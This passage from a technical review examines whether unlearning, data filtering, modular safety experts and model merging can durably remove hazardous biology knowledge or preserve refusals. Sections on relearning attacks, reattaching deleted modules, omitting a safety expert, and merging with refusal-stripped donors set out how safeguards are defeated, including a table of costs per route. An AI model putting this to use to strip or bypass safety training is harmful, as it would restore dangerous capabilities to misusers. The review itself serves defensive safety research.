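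This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can do more than hide knowledge, but the attacks were small. For biology, the attacker had 282 short texts paraphrasing about 94 facts. A group with a library of virology papers would have far more material, and neither paper tests an attack on that scale.

Relearning tests can also mislead in both directions. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU by 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Several other unlearned models regained little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities, so a developer who looked only at recovery would have chosen a broken model.

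Feng and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the model learns from the test. They fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, and it improved on questions about others it had never encountered, presumably because the right answers had something in common. Fine-tuned models that regained almost all their accuracy when choosing a letter from A to D also regained much less when the researchers scored the text of each answer, particularly after one of the two unlearning methods. This also suggests that multiple-choice rebounds can overstate what a person could get the model to write. Deeb and Roger's control rules out accidental teaching only for the invented birthdays.

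The cleanest comparison is with a model that never saw the material and is retrained in the same way. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for models that memorised answers. The model trained without the unwanted answers stayed poor at reproducing them throughout retraining, while the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, regained the ability. A model treated with one combination of methods stayed close to the model that had never seen the answers, although the retraining used only a tenth of the forgotten material.

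In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers replaced the weights entirely by training a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate an unlearned one. The new model had the same gaps in its knowledge but relearned the missing subject much more slowly than the old one. It had copied the old model's behaviour but not its weights, so the old model's quick recovery must have come from something left in those weights. Sondej and colleagues note that this method takes about as much compute as pretraining, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

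### Teaching a filtered model

If a model never learned virology, an attacker has to teach it the subject rather than recover suppressed knowledge. To measure how much teaching that takes, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, each on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data with a list of keywords that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers, flagging any document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage of higher-quality text. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage, so it removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.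 Outside biology, the filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The researchers had also tried circuit breaking on the unfiltered model. This form of post-training scrambles the model's internal activity when the target subject comes up, and fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Filtering thus removes the risk of reviving the capability by accident, which no method that leaves the knowledge in place has clearly done.

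O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. It uses about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining did, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They expect good data to be harder to get.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much fine-tuning filtered models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole medical documents, and the other removed only medical tokens (words and phrases), including those in otherwise unrelated documents. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many medical tokens to catch up as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only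 1.5 times as many.

That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures, a score on questions and the loss on medical papers, and a strict list of terms probably removes more of a subject than a balanced classifier does. Still, the difference suggests that the protection filtering provides varies widely. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their pretraining, for every method tested, and that this proportion fell most steeply for RMU.

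There is less evidence about deleted modules. SGTM matched strict filtering only in a model with 254 million parameters, and GRAM's test gave the attacker only half a million tokens per subject. If deletion does match filtering, it should be as durable as O'Brien and colleagues found filtering to be, but nobody has attacked a modular model on the scale of their tests.

### Handing the model the documents

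A model trained on filtered data can still use information provided in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, using a language model to make them hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

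Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the models were given the abstract. Filtered models that had also been through circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer, because the method disrupts the processing of biology text from any source. The two safeguards therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

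Planning laboratory work from dozens of papers is much harder than answering a question from an abstract, and it depends more on background knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could produce medical terms when prompted but almost always misused them, in one case describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such a model might copy a fact correctly from one paper but fail to detect that two papers contradict each other. However, the models Rathi and Radford tested were small and had no access to documents.

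For a hosted model, the developer can screen what users upload and what the search tool returns. With open weights, the user controls both, so removing a capability protects against misuse only when the missing information is hard to find.

### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, they faced the broader objection that it might stop being useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any knowledge they lack. They replied that the same objection applies to data filtering, which GRAM approximates, and that both would still help. They gave the example of a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology material so that it can derive dangerous instructions within the conversation. If the model were closed, the developer could monitor the material and flag it before the model gave any instructions.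 The model would also have to process perhaps millions of tokens that a model trained on virology would not need, so removal would at least make the attempt more expensive.

Monitoring does not help with open-weight models, because only the user sees the conversation. Expense is still an obstacle, but it falls as computing gets cheaper, and a user who keeps the model's notes pays most of it only once.

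How serious the objection is depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge can be deduced from what the model was allowed to keep. The facts in Deeb and Roger's test are at one extreme, since a model cannot work out the year an organisation began by reasoning. Many findings in virology are similar, because somebody had to discover them by experiment. Other parts of the subject follow from the cell biology and chemistry that stay in the core, and a strong model could probably reconstruct much of this material. Even the small retrained model in the NULLs experiments seems to have done so for some facts.

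The filtering experiments don't show whether a model could work out the removed knowledge by reasoning, because their models were too weak to derive much. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions, and didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. A better experiment would filter virology out of the training data for a model that reasons well, give the model time to think, and test which questions it can answer without documents. This would need far more computing power than any of these studies used.

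Continual learning could also bring back a removed capability. At present, a document that a user supplies affects one conversation. If the model updated its weights from its conversations, that document would become training data, and a filtered model could gradually learn virology from ordinary use by biologists. The developer of a hosted model could prevent this by keeping each customer's updates separate or by sending them to a removable module. With open weights, the user would decide whether to take these precautions.

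### Reattaching a module or training a substitute

The easiest way to restore a removed capability is to put back a copy of the missing module. In the REX experiments, returning the deleted experts to Qwen3.5 restored nearly all of its biology score without any training. The same applies to a filtered core with a virology adapter, which holds the knowledge from the virology papers. If an approved laboratory leaks the adapter file, anyone who has the core can load it. The protection therefore depends on how well the laboratory guards a small file.

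If no copy is available, an attacker can train a new adapter. This takes very little data if the model merely suppresses the capability. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), the researchers unlearned a deceptive behaviour, merged the change into the weights as a developer would before publishing them, and then trained a new adapter to restore the behaviour. Tests flagged the behaviour in about 3% of cases after training on ten examples, and in 88% after 25. A behaviour like this is probably easier to restore than a body of knowledge.

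In image generators, how easily a removed concept comes back depends heavily on the method of removal. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) trained small adapters on a few images of nudity, which various unlearning methods had erased. For the ESD method, the adapter raised the rate at which a detector found nudity from 20% to 68% of the original model's rate. For MACE, the rate rose from 9% to 25%. With a third method, the adapter restored nothing, but the quality of that model's images had collapsed, much like the broken language models in the TRIAGE study.

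If a model truly lacks knowledge of a subject, a replacement module has to supply that knowledge. Training one should take roughly as much text as teaching the subject to the whole model, although an adapter takes less memory to train and is easier to share. Once someone has trained one and put it online, others only need to download it.

### What each route costs

The figures in this table come from models of different sizes and from different tests, so they give only orders of magnitude.

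| Route | Data | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviving suppressed knowledge | From five samples to a general collection of web pages | As little as 20 minutes on one graphics processor | Weights, or a service for fine-tuning a hosted model |
| Teaching an absent subject | 305 million tokens of biology did not overcome filtering | More than 0.06% of pretraining for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | The same |
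| Supplying documents | The relevant papers | Extra processing at every use | A conversation or a search tool; the weights as well if circuit breaking is in the way |
| Reattaching a module | None | Almost none | Weights and a copy of the module |
| Training a substitute adapter | As for reviving or teaching | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service that offers adapters |

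Computing power is a minor obstacle in every row. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single modern data-centre chip can do that many in less than a day.

Obtaining training data is a larger obstacle, though it's unclear how large. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text. Part of the WMDP budget paid for expert-written questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the biology papers already exist. But the WMDP material is a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Text that teaches the truly dangerous steps is scarcer, and a person who could write it would need the model less.

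## Is safety training itself a removable part?

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, just as training on virology does, so its effects may also be concentrated in one part of the model. If a model's refusals come mainly from one module, the developer can improve that module without retraining everything else, but anyone who assembles the model from its parts can leave it out.

### BAR: a separate expert for safety

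The clearest example is BAR (branch, adapt, route), a method from Ai2 for adding skills to a finished assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model with one feed-forward network per layer. They trained four experts for it, one each for mathematics, code, tool use (writing commands for other software) and safety.

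Each expert trains separately alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks, as in FlexOlmo, Ai2's earlier design. The mathematics and code experts go through mid-training (continued pretraining on specialised text), then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts get only the fine-tuning. The safety expert's examples teach it to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

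FlexOlmo also keeps all the shared parts frozen. This works for mid-training, but it failed in BAR's later stages. With the shared parts frozen, the mathematics expert's reward stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of writing commands, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when the researchers also let the embeddings and the output layer change. (The output layer turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.)

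Morrison and colleagues attribute the difference to where each kind of learning takes place. New knowledge goes mostly into the feed-forward networks, which the expert has. New behaviour, such as reasoning before answering or following safety rules, also requires changes to attention, the embeddings and the output layer. The tool-use result fits this explanation, because commands use special tokens that the original model had never learned, and the embeddings and output layer are shared. The explanation for reinforcement learning is more speculative.

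BAR therefore unfreezes the shared parts in steps. They all stay frozen in mid-training, the embeddings and output layer can change in fine-tuning, and everything shared can change in reinforcement learning. The four experts then have different copies of the shared parts, so the researchers average them:

θ(shared) = (θ(maths) + θ(code) + θ(tools) + θ(safety)) / 4

Finally, they freeze everything except the router and train it on a 5% sample of the fine-tuning examples from all four subjects. In the main version, all five experts process every token, and the router only sets how much weight each one gets. Averaging did little harm to safety. The safety expert paired with only the original networks scored 94.6, and the full model scored 94.0.

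### Does a separate expert protect safety?

The overall score below averages seven categories, including safety. The safety score averages five tests. The last column shows the test that uses only harmless requests, where a low score means the model refuses too many of them.

| Model | Overall | Safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
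| Retrained on all four subjects, no mid-training | 47.8 | 92.8 | 98.8 |
| Original assistant trained further on all four | 45.3 | 93.1 | 89.2 |
| Four separate models merged, no mid-training | 36.9 | 78.5 | 98.8 |
| Four separate models merged after mid-training | 6.5 | 9.1 | 2.4 |

A model retrained from an earlier stage, with mid-training included, scored higher than BAR overall (50.5) but lower on safety (90.4). In the last row, mid-training had moved the separate models so far apart that their average hardly worked, so its safety score of 9.1 is weak evidence about refusals.

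Morrison and colleagues argue that training safety in isolation protects it. In an ordinary training sequence, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes last and can weaken the refusals the model learned earlier, and safety has no reinforcement learning stage of its own to restore them. In BAR, the late training on mathematics does not change the safety expert.

The scores support this only weakly. BAR's 1.2-point lead over the retrained model combines two larger differences in opposite directions. BAR averages 95.5 on the four tests of harmful requests, against 91.4 for the retrained model, but scores almost 11 points worse on harmless requests. BAR therefore refuses more of both kinds. Erosion of the retrained model's refusals would produce this pattern, but so would a different balance of training examples. Reinforcement learning also had no consistent effect on safety in the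 separate experts. It raised the mathematics expert's safety score by 2.7 points and lowered the code expert's by 2.0, though neither had received the dedicated safety training that the argument is about. A more direct test would compare the retrained model's refusals just before and just after its reinforcement learning.

The upgrade experiments are better evidence that the safety expert is independent of the other experts. When the researchers replaced the code expert with a stronger one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and the safety score fell from 94.3 to 94.0. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points, and the safety score rose from 92.9 to 94.0. Only the new expert and the router needed training. A developer could presumably upgrade the safety expert in the same way when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

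### Leaving the safety expert out

None of the BAR experiments deletes the safety expert from the finished model. In the closest test, the researchers added the experts one at a time. Adding the safety expert to the first three raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 62.8 to 90.0.

A score of 74.9 is well above the original assistant's 51.3, so some of the model's safety must come from elsewhere. Much of it seems to come from the general fine-tuning examples that the researchers mixed into every expert's training to preserve its broader abilities. The mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety when fine-tuned on mathematics alone and 72.7 when the general examples were included.

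Another experiment limited how many of the five experts could process each token. With only one expert per token, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2, while the safety score fell only to 86.5. The router could still choose the safety expert, so this experiment did not test deleting it either.

BAR's design suggests two consequences, though nobody has tested either. The first is that whoever assembles the model can leave out the safety expert. The other experts were trained without it and don't depend on it, so the result should resemble the version with three added experts. It would be about as good at mathematics, code and tool use as the full model, but much more willing to help with harmful requests.

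The second is that a deleted expert leaves traces in the shared parts. If θ₀ stands for the shared parameters before training and δ for the change that each expert's training made to them, the average is

θ(shared) = θ₀ + (δ(maths) + δ(code) + δ(tools) + δ(safety)) / 4

Deleting an expert's own networks therefore leaves a quarter of its δ behind. The safety expert had only fine-tuning, so its traces are in the embeddings and the output layer. An expert that also went through reinforcement learning would leave traces in the attention layers too. These traces are probably too weak to preserve a skill on their own. But unlike FlexOlmo's builders, a developer who deletes a virology expert from a model like this can't promise that nothing from the expert's training data remains. To promise that, the developer would have to recompute the average without the virology expert's copy and retrain the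 router.

Some designs deliberately make safety an add-on, so its contribution can be tested directly. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) left the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with no explicit safety training unchanged and added two small networks that take its internal vectors as input. One classifies the request, and if it looks unsafe, the other takes over the choice of words. The model's score on JailbreakBench, a test of safe responses to harmful requests, rose from 15 to 74. Its MMLU score fell from 51.2 to 48.7, compared with 46.0 after conventional safety fine-tuning. The design is meant to allow safety updates without retraining the whole model, but switching off the add-on also returns the model to its original state, with a JailbreakBench score of 15.

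*CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety adapter for Llama 3, which its maker had already trained to refuse harmful requests. For each prompt, a small gate scales the adapter's weight change ΔW by a number g between 0 and 1, so the model uses the weights W + gΔW. When a prompt seems harmless, g is low and the adapter has little effect. The adapter reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 32.3% to 0.5%. Removing it would return the rate to 32.3%, which is far from safe, but the model would keep its original refusal training. A developer who ships safety as a separate part can limit the damage from losing it by also training the core model to refuse.

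### Where refusal sits in an ordinary mixture of experts

In an ordinary MoE, no expert is set aside for safety, but the effects of refusal training could still be concentrated in a few experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for such experts in three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, OLMoE and Mixtral. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through each model, measured how often each expert was the router's first choice on each set, and took the difference. REX uses much the same method to find experts for biology.

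In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts were about equally common on both kinds of prompt, but a small number were clearly more common on one. Mixtral had no such group, probably because of its architecture. It uses two of its eight experts per layer for each token, so the average expert handles a quarter of all tokens. The average is an eighth in GPT-OSS, which uses 4 of 32, and in OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64. Mixtral's experts are also 7 times as large as those of GPT-OSS and 28 times as large as OLMoE's. Marbut and colleagues suggest that having a few large experts forced each one to handle many kinds of text instead of specialising.

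Even in GPT-OSS, the apparent safety experts are partly an effect of counting only the router's first choice. The router picks four experts for each token and gives them nearly equal weights. The first expert's weight is only 1.1 times the fourth's, so the first choice matters little more than the others. Counting all four spread the differences between harmful and harmless prompts over many more experts and removed most of the apparent concentration.

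The experts that the router favours on harmful prompts may not be the ones that produce refusals. Marbut and colleagues found that most of these experts were not the ones whose outputs carried the strongest refusal signal, and suggest that some experts detect harmful requests while others shape the response. Some of the signal also bypassed the experts, and this part seemed to grow in GPT-OSS and Mixtral when the prompt began with safety instructions. This may be because feed-forward networks store the refusals learned in training while attention applies instructions from the prompt, but the researchers did not isolate the attention layers to check. If refusals are spread across the model in this way, a developer who deletes experts to remove virology knowledge may also weaken some refusals, and should test both whether the knowledge is gone and whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

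Safety training can also leave many experts unchanged. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to resist three kinds of jailbreak. After training, 99% to 100% of its responses were harmless. But when the researchers made the trained model use the original model's routing for the same prompts, the share fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the improvement had come from the router sending jailbreaks to experts that already refused. This resembles fake unlearning, in which the router moves hazardous text away from the experts that hold the knowledge.

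RASA, a proposed remedy, first freezes the router and trains only the experts that successful jailbreaks activate most. It then trains the router to route a disguised request like the plain version, which the model already refuses. When the original routing was restored, a model trained this way still gave harmless responses 94% to 96% of the time.

The new refusals were concentrated in the repaired experts, about 10% to 15% of those in each layer. When Liang and colleagues undid the repair in those experts, the rate of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%, whereas reverting the same number of random experts left it at 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's rate from 10% to 74%, so safety training can be portable. Marbut and colleagues found refusals to be more scattered, but the findings don't conflict, because they studied refusals that the models'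 makers had trained in, while Liang and colleagues chose which experts would learn to refuse.

If a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model's safety is concentrated in a few experts, the model can lose most of its refusals when those experts change or stop receiving harmful requests. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that this can happen by accident, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can route harmful requests away from the experts that matter for safety. The paper proposes penalising such shifts during fine-tuning, which would help a company that wants to keep its model safe but would not stop someone who wants a model without refusals.

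### What remains when refusal is lost

A model that stops refusing still has its knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They estimated what a malicious user could get from each model by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP biology × compliance with dangerous requests

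To measure compliance, the researchers used a language model to write 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and an automated judge classified each response as a refusal or not. The safety gap is the difference in the product between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised the share of dangerous requests that most of the models complied with from under 5% to as high as 95%. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

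If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the product of accuracy and compliance rises from 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85% accuracy, but only from 0.03 to 0.52 for one with 55% accuracy. The increase therefore grows as models get larger and more accurate, and Dombrowski and colleagues saw the same trend in the Qwen 2.5 family. With safeguards on, the product stays low at almost every size, so a developer who tests only the finished assistant could miss the growing risk.

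The product is a rough measure. A model that guessed every answer would score 0.24 at 95% compliance, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. The researchers warn that accuracy on WMDP may overstate how well a model would answer the dangerous questions. Some ways of losing the safeguards made the models worse in general, lowering the rated quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points.

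Still, the formula shows why refusal training can't substitute for removing knowledge. Refusal training lowers only compliance, so its benefit disappears when the model loses its refusals. Deleting a virology module lowers accuracy, and the model still lacks whatever knowledge the deletion removed even after its refusals are gone.

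## Do safety training and unlearning survive merging?

Merging can weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it, whereas leaving out a safety expert is a deliberate choice. A company might take an open assistant that refuses harmful requests, merge it with a model someone else fine-tuned on medical questions, and publish the result. Because merging changes nearly every weight a little, no one can tell from the finished file whether the safety training, or an earlier unlearning step, still works.

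### The arithmetic of merging

If τᵢ = θᵢ − θ(base) is the task vector of fine-tuned model i, merging adds several of these vectors to the base model, each scaled by a coefficient λ:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢ τᵢ

With two fine-tuned models and both coefficients set to 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and both are 1.0 in the base. Safety training raises the first weight to 1.8 in one copy, and medical training raises the second to 1.6 in another, so the task vectors are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6). The average of the two models is (1.4, 1.3), which contains half of each change. If the model refuses harmful requests only when the first weight is above 1.5, averaging removes its refusals, even though medical training never changed that weight. Adding both task vectors to the base with coefficients of 1 gives (1.8, 1.6), which keeps both changes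 in full.

That remedy can fail when the vectors interfere, meaning they push the same weight in opposite directions. If the medical training also lowers the first weight by 0.5, coefficients of 1 give (1.3, 1.6), and the refusals are gone again. The developer could raise the safety coefficient further, but real models tolerate only small increases. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) scaled up the change that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The model's instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0.

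Two common merging methods, TIES and DARE, are designed to reduce interference. TIES discards the smallest changes in each vector. Where the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

The choice of base model also matters. If the base is an assistant that already refuses harmful requests, the formula keeps its safety training at full strength, and only interference from the added vectors can damage it. If the base is a raw pretrained model, safety training is one of the added vectors, and a coefficient below 1 shrinks it.

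Song and Zheng give a bound on how bad an average of two models can be:

loss(average) ≤ ½ loss(θ₁) + ½ loss(θ₂) + (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here β measures how sharply the loss can curve. The last term is small for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights are close together. But the bound guarantees little about safety. If the loss measures failures to refuse, and one of the two models often fails to refuse, the bound guarantees only that the merged model's loss will be no worse than about halfway between theirs.

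### How much safety is left

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they transfer misalignment along with expertise. A merged model can therefore inherit one parent's tendency to comply with harmful requests as well as its skill.

Hu and colleagues studied a milder case, in which people mix an assistant with the pretrained model it came from to reduce the overconfidence caused by assistant training. On a test of graduate-level science questions, assistant training raised the models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90%, with little gain in accuracy. Mixing some pretrained weights back in reduces the overconfidence and often raises accuracy.

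Hu and colleagues also tested the mixtures for safety with WMDP and ToxiGen, which uses machine-generated text to test how models handle implicit hate speech. The table shows results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Share of assistant weights | ToxiGen safety | Following instructions | MMLU-Pro | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 56.4 |
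| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.3 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 42.1 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.8 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 56.2 |

A mixture with 10% pretrained weights lost 28 points on ToxiGen, when it would have lost about 4 if safety shrank in proportion to the weights. Its score for following instructions fell by only 1. The ToxiGen score of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters also dropped sharply at 10%, from 82.8 to 58.1. Its WMDP score stayed between about 60% and 62% in every mixture, which is unsurprising because both parent models have the hazardous knowledge. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) describes a more general pattern in which merging preserves knowledge that the models share but interferes with knowledge that only one of them has.

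However, ToxiGen is a narrow test that doesn't measure whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. Gemma's score was also 43.2 or 43.3 in every mixture that was at least half pretrained weights, which looks more like the bottom of the test's range than a steady level of safety.

Hu and colleagues seem too reassuring when they argue that these merges add no new risk to open models. They reason that anyone can already download the pretrained model and that no mixture is less safe than that, but some of their Qwen mixtures scored slightly worse than the pretrained model on both tests. More importantly, a pretrained model follows instructions badly, whereas the mixture with 90% assistant weights follows them almost as well as the assistant. If that mixture also refuses fewer harmful requests than the assistant, it could be more useful to a malicious person than either parent model. The argument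 also doesn't address the case of a company that deploys a merged model believing its safeguards are intact.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged new skills into safety-trained assistants. They built 120 merged models from three assistants, two donors, four merging methods and five coefficients. One donor was a mathematics adapter, and the other was a public model whose makers had removed its refusals. The researchers gave every merged model 400 harmful prompts and counted a response as a failure only when two automated judges both rated it unsafe.

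Two of the assistants started with failure rates of 17% and 20%. Merging in the mathematics donor never raised these rates and sometimes more than halved them, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The donor without refusals raised the rates to as much as 54% and 61%. The third assistant, which had weaker safety training, started at 48%, and both donors raised its rate. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of one another, so the choice of models mattered much more than the choice of method.

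These scores come from fixed prompts, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. Ma and colleagues therefore ran automated attacks on a selection of merged models and extended this part of the study to six assistants. Models that had looked equally safe on fixed prompts differed widely under attack. Against mathematics merges that had looked safe, one type of attack succeeded 60% to 76% of the time for three of the assistants and 14% to 24% of the time for two others.

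This weakness often existed before the merge. For one of the fragile assistants, the same attack succeeded 64% of the time before the merge and 60% after it. A company that tests its merged model only with a fixed list of prompts could therefore miss a weakness that the original assistant already had. Ma and colleagues point to earlier findings that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, the part that a fixed prompt tests. But they found no property of the weights that predicts which assistants will be fragile.

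### When refusal survives and judgement doesn't

A model may need safety skills besides refusal, such as judging how harmful a request is. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two copies with equal weights, using four methods.

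| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The merged models kept almost all of their refusal behaviour, but their grading accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because they often refused instead of giving a grade. The two vectors hardly interfered in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). But the refusal vector was 4 to 5 times as large as the grading vector in every layer, so halving both may leave enough of the refusal change to work but too little of the grading change. TIES makes the imbalance worse because it favours larger changes. Where the two vectors would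 change a parameter in opposite directions, it kept the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

The refusal model had also trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues cut its training data to match the other model's, three of the four merging methods still left grading accuracy at 10.5% or lower. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, raised it to 20.0%, but the merged model then refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, so no merge kept both skills. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of skills, and the researchers did not try the obvious remedy of using unequal coefficients or rescaling the two vectors to the same size.

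Differences in the size of the safety change after scaling, relative to what the merge adds to it, explain much of the disagreement among these studies. In Hu and colleagues' mixtures, the pretrained model dilutes the safety training. BAR's merged baseline also diluted it, by averaging it with three other changes, and scored lower on safety than BAR itself. Ma and colleagues' formula keeps the base model's safety training in full, so a harmless donor does little damage unless that training was already weak. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, refusal was the larger of the two changes and survived being halved.

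The tests also differ, ranging from hate speech to fixed requests to adaptive attacks. Nobody has yet varied the base, the coefficients and the tests one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Repairing the damage

The same arithmetic can put safety back. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair this by merging only the layers that seem to have drifted. They assume that the user has fine-tuned an assistant with an adapter. They first compute, for each layer, the difference between the assistant's weights and those of the pretrained model:

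V = W(assistant) − W(pretrained)

This difference stands for the safety training, although it also includes everything else the model learned on the way to becoming an assistant. They then measure how well the adapter's change ΔW lines up with it:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they treat the layer as damaged and replace its change with a mixture:

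ΔW(new) = α ΔW + (1 − α) ΔW(safe)

ΔW(safe) comes from another adapter, trained on up to 2,500 safety examples. This adapter has to be trained once for each assistant, but can then be reused for any task.

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with several other repairs, including merging the whole fine-tuned model with the assistant from before fine-tuning. The harm scores below are the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that an automated judge flagged as unsafe.

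| Model and task | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | Harm | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| | Task score | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | Harm | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |
| | Task score | 54.6 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 2, biomedical questions | Harm | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| | Task score | 55.2 | 72.6 | 64.5 | 72.2 |

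Merging the whole model lowered the task score by 1 to 11 points, because it dilutes the new skill along with the damage to safety. SafeMERGE barely lowered the task score. On Llama 2, however, neither method fully returned the harm score to its original level. A higher threshold makes SafeMERGE replace more layers, which improves safety further but starts to reduce the task score.

Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, similarly report that adding an alignment vector to the domain vector made Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of those subjects.

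These harm scores come from fixed prompts, so Ma and colleagues' warning applies to them too. When Ma and colleagues ran SafeMERGE, it matched their own repair on fixed prompts and mathematics. SafeMERGE looked better under one type of attack but had no advantage under another.

Their own repair works before the merge. It uses a public copy of the assistant without refusals to estimate which directions in the weights carry refusal, and removes the part of the donor's task vector that lies along them:

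θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢ P τᵢ

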